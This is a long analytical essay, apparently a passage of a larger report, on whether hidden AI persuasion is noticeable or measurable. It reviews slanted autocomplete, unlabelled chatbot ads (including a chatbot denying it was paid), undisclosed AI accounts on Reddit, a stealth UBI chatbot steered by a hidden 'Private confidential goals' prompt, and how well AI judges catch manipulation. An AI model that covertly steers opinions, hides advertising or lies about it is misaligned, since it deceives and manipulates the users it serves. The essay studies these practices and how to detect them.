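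One participant had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". The participant checked each suggestion and found it acceptable, but checking them one at a time could not reveal the slant, which was in the selection of suggestions.

The logs fit this account. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster, apparently because they spent much of the saved time reading suggestions. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays people wrote with it. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of it appearing in the essay by 3.97. When the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, the factor was still 1.65. If a topic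 would otherwise appear in 20% of essays, these factors would raise that share to about 50% and 29%, respectively.

Part of this link may exist because writers influenced the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so somebody who brought up bullying would get suggestions about bullying. But this can't explain why the two groups of AI users wrote about such different topics, because the assistants were randomly assigned.

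Participants generally felt in control, since they could always delete or change the text. One denied being influenced because they had rejected some of the suggestions. Another noticed that the essay had drifted from its neutral starting position but didn't mind, because the drift seemed reversible. The participant who most clearly noticed the slant, calling the suggestions "skewed" in their agenda, had a much more negative view of social media than the assistant expressed. Even this participant spent part of the essay arguing against the assistant's points, so the assistant still helped shape what the essay discussed.

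### Advertisements inside the answer

In a paid recommendation, the user sees the product's name but not the reason it was recommended. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that picked a product to suit the conversation and worked it into the reply. If a user asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, the chatbot could recommend a particular calorie-tracking app. It also built a profile of the user as they talked and tailored the pitch to it.

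The researchers randomly assigned participants to six versions of the chatbot and analysed results from 179 people. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or the stronger GPT-4o, and had no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Participants believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They did three set tasks, such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter, then a task of their own, and then used the chatbot freely for three minutes. The survey did not mention advertising until after they had rated the chatbot.

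Conversations contained about eight product mentions on average. Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of the people who were shown advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of the people who were shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and at most four clicked on it. In every group, roughly a third of participants said they could tell when a chatbot was advertising, a third said they couldn't, and a third said it depended.

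Tang and Shin (2026) write in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that most participants didn't recognise that they were being manipulated. The figure for noticing the label is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a person can miss a small blue link and still suspect the recommendation. Roughly 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising, and one asked if it was a "spokesbot". Another complained that the chatbot had said no when they asked whether it was being paid to advertise.

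People who got unlabelled advertisements from GPT-4o rated the chatbot as more helpful and more credible than people who got no advertisements from the same model did. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Still, a company that tracked only satisfaction scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The same caution applies to the user ratings in a later field experiment on stealth persuasion.

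Several participants noticed brands such as Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular. This was a sensible inference, since a chatbot would often mention popular brands even if nobody had paid for it. Tang and Shin rightly advise users to be more suspicious when a brand is new or little known, but this gives users little protection against well-known companies that pay to be mentioned.

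The people who noticed the advertising seem to have had something to compare it with. One called it "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that", and 173 of the 179 participants had used ChatGPT before. *Ads that Talk Back* warns that detection could get harder once mainstream chatbots carry advertisements too. It could also get harder if the advertisements were rarer, since the study's chatbot inserted one wherever it was even remotely relevant. Tang and Shin report that OpenAI was rolling out advertisements in ChatGPT by May 2026, though the company had said they would not alter ChatGPT's replies.

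### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich went further and hid the AI itself. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they ran semi-automated accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, describes three kinds of AI comment, which they assigned to posts at random. Some came from models that saw only the post. Others came from models that also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. A researcher read every comment before it was posted.

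Over roughly four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and collected 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The draft's own analysis covers only 478 of 1,061 posts because it excludes those that were later deleted. On those 478, the AI comments won a delta between 9% and 18% of the time, depending on the type, against 3% for comments by ordinary users. Excluding more than half of the posts could distort the rates, for instance if people who got nothing out of a discussion were more likely to delete it.

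This is almost the reverse of the autocomplete result. The people who awarded deltas noticed the effect and said so publicly, but they were wrong about who or what had changed their minds. Awarding a delta is also a courtesy on a forum devoted to changing one's view, so some of the 137 deltas may have been polite concessions rather than signs of a new belief.

The draft states that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. This is evidence that the comments passed as human, but it comes from the people who ran the deception and covers only suspicions that somebody voiced. The forum's extensive civility rules may also discourage users from accusing one another of being bots.

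Reddit's automated spam filters did better than the users and caught 21 of the 34 accounts. The filters probably reacted to the accounts' behavior rather than their arguments, and flagging an account as spam does not reveal that it is part of a persuasion experiment. The forum learned about the experiment because the researchers disclosed it, which a real propagandist would have no reason to do.

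The disclosure caused an outcry, mainly because the people in the experiment had not agreed to take part. The university stood by its ethics committee's approval of the study but indicated that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal action against the university, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The researchers left their names off the draft and never formally published the study, so its persuasion rates deserve less confidence than the autocomplete results, even though its setting was more realistic.

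### Why introspection is a poor instrument

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people are bad at identifying what influenced them. In one study from the classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

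Another of their studies is closer to autocomplete. People memorised pairs of words, and some people's lists included "ocean" and "moon". When the experimenters later asked for the name of a detergent, these people were more likely to say Tide. Asked why, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, their mother used it, or they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often haven't observed its cause. Instead, they come up with a plausible theory, much as an outsider would, and the theory is sometimes correct. The participants who pointed to popularity to explain the chatbot's mention of LinkedIn were theorising about a machine in the same way. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can usually report what they were attending to, what they felt and what they planned. Someone who used the slanted autocomplete can therefore say which suggestion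 appeared and whether they pressed tab. It is much harder for them to say what they would have written without the suggestion, because that situation never happened and they have no memory of it.

People also tend to think that persuasion works better on others than on themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the "third-person effect" in 1983. One of his examples came from the Second World War, when Japanese planes dropped leaflets on a unit of Black American soldiers with white officers, urging the soldiers not to risk their lives for white people. The unit was withdrawn the next day. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had affected the soldiers, and suspected that they had influenced the officers, who feared that the soldiers would be persuaded. The belief can lead people to underestimate the influence on themselves or overestimate the influence on others. Most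 people can't be less easily swayed than the typical person, so many who think they are must be wrong. Someone who is sure that a chatbot is brainwashing everybody else may also be overestimating its effect.

People find a slant even harder to notice when they agree with it. The Transmitter describes experiments in which people trusted flattering AI responses more and often called the models "objective" or "fair", even when the models merely echoed their views. In the co-writing interviews, the clearest complaint about a slant came from someone who disagreed with it. If this pattern is general, complaints of bias partly reflect how much users disagree with a system, and a slant towards what most of its users already believe would draw the fewest complaints.

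### What personal testimony is worth

People's denials that an AI system influenced them are very weak evidence that it didn't. Most people in the autocomplete experiments said something like "It didn't influence me" after their opinions had shifted, and people who had not been influenced would say so too.

Users' reports of bias are only slightly better evidence. In the autocomplete experiments, about 25% of users declined to call a slanted assistant balanced. If we guess that 15% would also decline to call an even-handed one balanced, then a user is about 1.7 times as likely to decline when the assistant is slanted. One user declining would raise the probability that the assistant is slanted from 50% to about 63%. One user calling it balanced would lower that probability from 50% to only about 47%.

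Many reports together are much stronger evidence than one. If 25 out of 100 users complained, that result would be about 30 times as probable with the slanted assistant as with the even-handed one. This assumes that the users judged independently and that 15% of users would complain about an even-handed assistant. If 25% would, the complaints are no evidence of a slant.

"It changed my mind" deserves somewhat more weight, particularly if the person can name the argument that did it and the opinion they held before. But it is still the person's theory about what caused the change, and, as Carroll and colleagues warned, people may say yes because the question suggests it. Such testimony is also little evidence of whether someone was directing the influence. The Reddit users who awarded deltas took part in the conversation and still did not know that a university was behind it.

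Testimony is most useful when it concerns what appeared on the screen, because other people can check that. Users who posted Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025, for example, didn't need to know how the replies had affected them. A complaint of bias also counts for more when the bias favors the witness's own views. A tenant who says a chatbot is too favorable to tenants when discussing rent control is unlikely to be mistaking disagreement for bias. It therefore makes sense to ask people on both sides before concluding that nobody has noticed any bias.

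People can rely less on introspection if they keep a written record. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Someone who does this and dates the page can later check whether their opinion has changed, as the researchers could with the answers they had collected weeks in advance, but the record alone won't show whether the AI changed it.

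## How much can hidden persuasion move opinion, and could the change be measured?

Chatbots can change people's opinions a great deal when they argue openly. But in the one long field experiment that told a chatbot to persuade its users discreetly, the chatbot barely changed their opinions, mostly because it rarely found an opportunity to persuade them and said little when it did. An effect that small is hard to measure even with thousands of participants and a control group, and would be almost impossible to detect across a country without a control group.

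### What open persuasion can do

Open argument gives a rough ceiling for how far a chatbot could move someone's opinion in one conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

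Compared with that control group, ordinary crowd workers moved people by 4.7 points. The researchers also ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and selected the best tenth, who moved people by 7.2 points. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. In a later experiment, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did slightly worse than the debaters.

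The last experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Linch, writing for Forethought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about larger donations.

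The debaters improved only slightly after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and they still lost. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per message and made it wait a minute and a half before replying, as the debaters typically did. Without those limits, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under them. Across humans and machines, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their impression that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

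A covert persuader can't easily use this method, because 37 claims about one policy in 15 minutes are hard to miss. The persuader could still make a few false claims, and the near-zero correlation suggests that users wouldn't catch them.

Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either. An assistant that people use every day could repeat its arguments, but these experiments didn't test whether repetition would sustain the effect.

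### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came much closer to the situation people worry about. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks, from August to late September 2026:

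- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to persuade them.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the unmodified chatbot, and then had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The hidden instruction concerned universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Under the heading "Private confidential goals", it told the model to argue against the view of UBI the user held before the experiment. The model was to wait until the conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, then add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. A second model looked for mentions of UBI that seemed forced, and if a closing paragraph contained one, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

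After eight weeks, the stealth group had moved 0.034 SD in the intended direction, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. Stealth persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

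The chatbot had few chances to persuade users about UBI. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never saw UBI mentioned, and it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

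Some people in the stealth group never heard the intended argument, but that explains only part of the weak result. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard it by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came through those people, they moved by an average of about 0.07 SD (0.034/0.51), which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

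The tenfold gap probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many stealth arguments were weeks old by the final survey. If the 0.36 SD faded to a seventh, as the AI's effect did in the British experiments, about 0.05 SD would remain. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of either effect lasted. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 SD. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers chose it after seeing the data and people's own behaviour determined who was in it.

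### Did the participants notice?

On average, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased (0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). Velez and colleagues conclude that participants noticed even a restrained attempt at persuasion, and that a company trying this could lose customers.

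On average, stealth users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than control users did, but one person's rating would be almost useless for detecting hidden persuasion. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.12 SD means that a randomly chosen stealth user would rate the chatbot as more biased than a randomly chosen control user about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers could detect the difference only because they had about 2,000 ratings and knew who had used which version.

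Neither trust in the platform nor the number of messages people sent fell measurably. The message count is not very informative, because the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, and people who say they would rather stop using a chatbot may well carry on while they are being paid. Participants had also consented to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

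Some conditions of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, the payments kept people talking, and the new features steered them towards economics. Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Other conditions made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade, let it argue more forcefully or feed it biased sources. Participants had also used this chatbot for only a month, and many people have used their usual assistant for much longer.

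### Feeds, and what switching them off reveals

X's feed algorithm seems to have moved people more than the stealth chatbot did. In the 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks moved 0.12 SD to the right in their views on policy and news. The interval, from 0.04 to 0.21, overlaps with that of the stealth experiment, so the real gap could be small. Still, a feed has far more opportunities to influence people, because about half of the posts in X's algorithmic feed were political and users saw them every time they opened the app, without having to raise the subject themselves.

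The algorithm also showed posts by news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts by political activists 27% more often. Opinion shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats. A feed like this may mostly persuade people who are already inclined to agree.

Switching the algorithm off did not move people's opinions back, apparently because they kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. Gauthier and colleagues found that, after the experiment, people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not.

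The asymmetry might also arise because people who choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. The researchers reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, and the asymmetry remained. They could not rule out differences in personality, such as a greater desire for control.

The best-known evidence that feed algorithms don't affect politics comes from an experiment during the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced consenting Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not significantly change. A companion experiment, *Like-minded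 sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures.

These are good experiments, and they make it unlikely that a few months without the algorithm would have changed American politics. But they can't show what the algorithm had done before 2020, by which time most users had spent years with it. Facebook may also have been running an unusual version of the algorithm. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) mentions a temporary measure on the platform that may explain why the algorithmic feed carried less untrustworthy content. Changing one person's feed also doesn't change what everyone else writes. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and those posts appear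 in chronological feeds too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the Facebook and Instagram study.

Having people leave a platform altogether is a more drastic test, and it has produced political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In another, deactivation during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although that result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

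If switching off a suspected chatbot produced no measurable change in opinion, that would be equally weak reassurance. The stealth experiment avoids this problem because everybody starts with the unmodified system, and the researchers then add the slant for a random group. This requires people who are new to the slant, who are much easier to find than people new to chatbots. It also requires control over the system, which outsiders normally lack unless they build their own.

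### How many people an experiment needs

Small effects require very large experiments. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect in SD)²

The 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the experiment would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For an effect of 0.034 SD, the formula gives 15.7/0.00116, or about 13,600 people in each group. Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people needed.

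| Influence | Effect (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation about UBI | 0.36 | about 120 |
| Seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed | 0.12 | about 1,100 |
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion about UBI | 0.034 | about 13,600 |
| An effect half as large as that | 0.017 | about 54,300 |

Velez and colleagues had only 2,566 people in their final comparison, and most of the variation in opinions about UBI had nothing to do with the chatbot, because people already disagreed about it. To reduce this noise, the researchers used participants' answers to questions about UBI from six surveys before the experiment. They could then measure how far people had moved from where they would otherwise be expected to end up.

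Without adjustment, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) would have been about 0.04 SD with these group sizes, which is larger than the effect itself. Adjustment reduced it to 0.018 SD. Because precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, matching this without adjustment would have required nearly five times as many participants. With adjustment, about 2,800 people per group would have been enough for 80% power.

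Even with the adjustment, the experiment was a little too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, a study like this would detect it only about 60% of the time with the preregistered one-sided test. The result is therefore better evidence that the effect was small than that it was above zero.

A platform can detect much smaller effects. In 2010, researchers ran a randomised experiment on Facebook with messages encouraging people to vote in the American congressional elections. The messages reached 61 million users, and the researchers checked 6 million of those users against public voting records. *Social influence and political mobilization*, a later paper by the same team, puts the direct effect at about 60,000 additional voters, or one for every thousand people in the experiment. No outside group could recruit enough volunteers to detect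 an effect that small.

A company that secretly slanted its chatbot would have the same advantage, and could measure the effect on users' opinions even while outsiders could not tell whether there was one. If it gave the slanted version to a million random users, withheld it from another million and surveyed them all, it could detect a shift of about 0.004 SD, a little over a tenth of the stealth effect.

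### A one-point shift in a whole country

Suppose that a popular chatbot begins to favour rent control for all its users on the same day, and that national support for rent control rises by one percentage point over the following year. Polls could detect the rise, but they would be expensive. Two polls of 1,000 people each would be too small, because the margin of error for the difference between them is more than four points. With about 39,000 people in each poll, the chance of detecting a one-point change would be 80%.

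Attributing the rise to the chatbot is much harder, because public opinion also moves for other reasons. Suppose support for rent control normally changes each year by an amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Support would then rise or fall by at least one point in about 62% of ordinary years. If the chatbot adds exactly one point, a one-point rise is only 1.13 times as probable with the chatbot's influence as without it. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of such influence should raise that estimate to 22%.

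More polling would not help, because this calculation already assumes that the polls are perfect. The uncertainty is about how opinion would have moved without the chatbot, which no poll can measure. Waiting would also help little. If the chatbot added a point every year for ten years, and each year's ordinary drift was independent, a ten-point rise would still be only 3.5 times as probable with the influence as without it.

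An effect is easier to detect when some people haven't been exposed, because whatever moves everybody cancels out when researchers compare the groups. Researchers could make this comparison if, for example, the slanted version reached 25 American states a year before the other 25. If opinion in each state drifts around the national trend with an SD of 1.5 points a year, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. Researchers would then have roughly a two in three chance of detecting a one-point effect, again assuming that the polls are accurate.

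Companies have little reason to release updates this way. Comparing users with non-users is a poor substitute, because people choose whether to use a chatbot. Users also talk to non-users. In the Facebook voting experiment, an estimated 280,000 more people voted because a friend had received the message, over four times as many as the message influenced directly. If a chatbot's users persuade their friends in the same way, non-users' opinions shift too, and the difference between the groups understates the total effect.

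### Where is the effect in the real world?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli finds no sign that AI persuasion affected the American midterms of November 2026, though such an effect might be expected if AI can beat champion debaters. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Yet Republicans did badly, and the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message reported that only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

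The low reply rate is strong evidence that this kind of campaign achieves little. Most of the voters who replied soon lost interest, but even if every one of them had shifted by 21 points, as people did after the open conversation about UBI, support among all the targeted voters would have risen by less than 0.4 points.

The election result is weaker evidence. Polls that can be wrong by four points can't show whether AI moved the vote by one. Comparing the polls with the result would also miss voters whom the advertisements persuaded early in the campaign, because the polls would already include their new preferences. Advertisements made with AI also differ from conversations with AI. The result still counts against a very large effect, such as a ten-point swing to the side that spent the most.

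The political communication researcher Felix Simon attributes the missing effects to a shortage of attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, because the experiments pay people to talk to the chatbot. He cites an estimate that once a campaign has paid to reach voters, persuading one of them costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and about $100 by traditional methods, a saving too small to transform campaigning.

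A slanted assistant gets attention more easily than a campaign's text message because users come to it, though usually for reasons other than politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, policy and social issues, broadly defined, accounted for 5.75%. An assistant that slanted its answers on all of these subjects would therefore have about eleven times as many chances to persuade users as one that slanted only its answers about elections.

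Small shifts in opinion can decide close elections, and Velez and colleagues write that an effect like theirs could matter in one. If 40% of voters used a slanted chatbot and it moved support among them by one point, total support would rise by 0.4 points and the margin between two sides would change by 0.8 points. In a referendum with five million votes, that is 40,000 votes. A result close enough for this to decide could equally be decided by other small influences, such as the weather. The one-point estimate is also compatible with no effect, and it comes from an issue on which people are unusually easy to persuade.

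People are also using chatbots for more of their daily lives, which should create more openings, though it is unclear how much this would matter. Participants whose earlier conversations had suggested many openings for UBI heard about it 2.4 times as often as those with few, but they were no more persuaded. Even they averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations over the eight weeks, which may explain the result and makes it weak evidence about a chatbot that raises a subject every day.

 

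The most convincing reply is that a restrained test on a single issue may understate what a determined effort could do. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot on the same platform in which they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. A hidden instruction to present social media favourably moved opinions by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. As in the autocomplete experiments, the subject was already set, so the chatbot didn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. The subject is also set when tenants ask a slanted chatbot about rent control, so the chatbot could influence them considerably more than the UBI result suggests, even if it never reached most voters.

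Researchers also can't ethically try everything that a propagandist would. Linch considers the Reddit experiment, in which AI accounts invented personal histories, a more realistic picture of illegitimate persuasion than a polite policy discussion. Linch still places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, mainly because its visible effects on the world are so slight. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

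A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder, and either would make the persuasion easier to notice. In the UBI experiment, the open conversation was about ten times as persuasive as the stealth chatbot, and participants' ratings of bias also rose by about ten times as much (1.28 SD against 0.12). A harder push would also leave more evidence in the chatbot's answers, which outsiders can collect without measuring anyone's opinion.

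## Can testing an AI system's answers reveal a hidden slant?

Outsiders can find a slant by testing an AI system's answers if the slant is common or if they know what to look for. Rare slants are much harder to find, because a tester who judges answers one at a time will mostly flag answers that aren't slanted. Putting the same questions to two versions of the system can work better. This may reveal a slant that affects one answer in a hundred, without showing which answers are slanted.

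### Two slants that outsiders found

In July 2025, users of Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a political question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, bought an account to check and saw the behaviour on the first attempt. When asked to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard had already found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer concerned Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* mentions similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

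People could find this without statistics because Grok displayed its searches to anyone who clicked on them. A model that had learned Musk's views in training would not have needed to look them up, and testers would have had only its answers as evidence. Grok's answers were inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it produced a long comparison of the two sides.

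The searches establish presence and show a slant in the sources that Grok consulted. They are weaker evidence of a slant in its answers, since nobody systematically compared those with the answers Grok would have given without the searches. The evidence on direction is mixed. Musk's views apparently steered some answers, but the instructions that Grok repeated to Willison didn't mention him and called for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that the model had information about who owned xAI and looked up the owner's opinions when a user asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Nobody measured an effect, and concealment is doubtful because the searches were visible.

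NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found a different kind of slant in September 2026. It asked seven chatbots election questions, using prompts that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning websites posing as local news. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. A reader who sees The Alaska Navigator cited, for example, can't tell from the name that the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind it.

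The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24). With so few answers, the margin of error for each chatbot is nearly 20 percentage points, so the order in the middle of the ranking means little. The overall rate of 48.2% doesn't apply to election answers in general, because NewsGuard built its questions around the sites.

NewsGuard's audit shows that the chatbots passed on partisan material without labelling it. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period, so a chatbot that drew on whatever was available would probably have used left-leaning sites more often too. The sites' owners have political aims, and readers couldn't see who they were, but the audit is not evidence that the owners were trying to steer chatbots or that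 any AI company favoured them. NewsGuard did not test whether anyone believed the answers or voted differently. It also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension that displays source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

Comparisons with other products help interpret such results. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT cited sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. An AI product can therefore avoid citing such sites, but weak filtering is a more likely explanation for ChatGPT's citations than a plan by OpenAI to help Democrats. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots and search engines cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates. Someone who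 tested only the chatbots might have blamed AI for a weakness that search engines share.

### Judging answers one at a time

Slanted wording is harder to count than searches or links. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) examined whether AI judges could recognise "hidden intentions", meaning covert, goal-directed patterns in a model's outputs that can steer what users believe or do. Its ten categories include undisclosed product promotion, political framing, emotional pressure, flattery that mirrors the user's beliefs, invented consensus ("most people think...") and unjustified claims of expertise. The others are strategic vagueness, refusal to answer legitimate questions, unsafe computer code and disinformation.

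In a preliminary case study, the researchers gave three publicly available models five prompts for each category, and every model produced at least one example. They chose prompts likely to produce the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how common it is. It also doesn't show that anyone intended the behaviour. One of their examples of emotional manipulation is Grok 3 mocking a user who had ordered a family-size pizza for one, which could just be the chatbot's style of humour.

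The main experiment used answers to 4,000 prompts. Half of the answers contained an overt example of one of the ten behaviours, and the researchers knew which answers these were. They asked AI judges to pick out the manipulative answers. In one condition, they gave the judge a description of the particular behaviour to look for, and in the other, they told it only to look for manipulation. The table gives average results for five of the judges.

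| Judge | Told what to look for: real cases caught | Told: innocent answers flagged | Not told: real cases caught | Not told: innocent answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 10% | 80% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 11% | 73% | 10% |
| o3 | 78% | 10% | 48% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 15% | 98% | 66% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 85% | 8% | 60% | 4% |

Without a description of the manipulation to look for, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of them but also flagged two thirds of the innocent ones. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct, because an answer can contain a second kind of manipulation that the researchers hadn't labelled, but this can't explain the misses. Giving the judge all ten descriptions at once worked better than giving it none but worse than giving it the right one, and o3 still missed a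 third of the manipulative answers.

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that stronger models don't solve the problem. GPT-5.4 made about half as many false alarms as the older GPT-4.1 when neither had a description, but it missed more real cases. This compares only two models from one company, and newer judges may do better. But the examples in this experiment were overt, and each fitted into a single reply. A deliberately hidden slant would be subtler and might be spread over a long conversation.

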